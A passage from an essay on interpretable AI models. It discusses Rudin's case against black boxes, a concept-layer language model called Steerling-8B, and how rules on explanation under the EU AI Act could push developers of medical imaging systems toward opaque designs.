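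Rudin also disputes the belief that interpretable models are less accurate. She finds that simple models often do about as well as complex ones when the inputs are meaningful quantities in a table. For example, a few rules based mainly on age and previous offences were about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts have used to predict reoffending. She expects this because many different models usually fit a dataset almost equally well, and a large collection of such models probably includes one that people can understand.

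She proposes that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder version would require developers to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives were. This version seems hard to object to, because it bans nothing and makes the people best placed to find a simple model responsible for looking for one.

Her first argument is strongest against surrogates, which imitate the whole model. A test of whether a watermark changes the output does not imitate the model, so its result can be correct even though it is incomplete. Her argument about accuracy is less certain for scans, whose raw inputs are pixels rather than quantities like age. She points to image networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training images. These show which examples the network matched, but a doctor may still see a different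 similarity from the one the network used.

Explanations had only a small benefit in the clinical experiments, so a design rule that made the model more than a few percentage points less accurate would probably harm patients overall. Some interpretable designs lose almost no accuracy, though. A modest rule would require developers to use a network on which CAM is exact, such as a standard ResNet, or to justify a different choice.

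Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, offer the most ambitious recent evidence that the trade-off for interpretability can be small. Their senior author, Julius Adebayo, also led the weight-randomisation study of heat maps. The team trained Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters, to route its output through a layer of concepts that people can name. For the training, they built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used it to label over a trillion tokens of text.

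Each candidate word's score is the sum of contributions from named concepts and a remainder that none of them covers. In an invented example, a word gets 1.5 from "infection", 0.8 from "children" and 0.4 from the remainder, for a total of 2.7. As with CAM, the division is exact because only additions follow. It also shares CAM's limit, because the transformer that works out which concepts are present is not itself made of named concepts. Training also hides words at random so that the model learns what a missing word means, which addresses the objection that occlusion produces unnatural inputs.

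Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the concept layer over a thousandfold range of computing power to measure its effect on performance. They report a small penalty that stayed constant with scale, while the models' concepts became better aligned with human labels. Steerling-8B came within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark results of similar-sized models that had used 2 to 16 times more computing power. The runs with and without the layer are better evidence of its effect, because the benchmark comparison can't separate that effect from differences in the amount of training.

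These are the developers' own results, and they concern text. A scan reader built this way would need a library of visual concepts that radiologists recognise, and someone would have to label the images. The work weakens a developer's claim that interpretability must take more resources as models grow, but it doesn't yet justify requiring such a design for medical imaging.

### Who gains from the plea

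If developers can avoid a legal duty to explain a system by claiming that explanation tools don't work on it, they have an incentive to choose opaque designs. Suppose two networks diagnose equally well. Testing and documenting explanations for the first would cost €1 million, while the law excuses the second because nobody can explain it. The developer saves €1 million by choosing the second. It also has no reason to look for a method that would work, since finding one would bring the duty back. It could also create the obstacle itself, for example by putting the model behind an interface that returns only a label. The phrase "where applicable" in Article 13 creates this risk, because a provider that builds no capacity for explanation has none to describe.

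A rule that requires an explanation but doesn't require anyone to check it creates the opposite problem. A developer who needs a convincing picture can probably find one among the many possible Grad-CAM maps of a vision transformer. The rule would leave a team that admitted it had no heat map, as Li and colleagues did, worse off than a team whose map didn't match its network.

So a developer that pleads incompatibility should face requirements at least as demanding as the duty that the plea replaces. The Court of Justice's approach to trade secrets offers a model, since a company may keep its formula from the customer but has to show it to the authority. The developer could likewise keep its architecture, but would have to open the system to outside queries and supply more evidence of performance, including separate results for groups of patients. The US test for decision-support software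 already has a similar effect, because software that a clinician can't check loses its exemption from device law.

Such pressure might also produce better tools. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Cornelia Kutterer expects oversight to be difficult when nobody understands how a system decides, but suggests that the Act may push developers to study the problem. MambaLRP appeared quickly, which gives this some support, though no regulator prompted its developers.

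Extra requirements could also keep a useful system from reaching patients, and a hospital research group would find them harder to meet than a large company would. But querying a network as small as the lung cancer model costs very little. Most of the added expense would come from validating the model on more patients, at more than one hospital. The model needs that validation before anyone relies on it, with or without a heat map.
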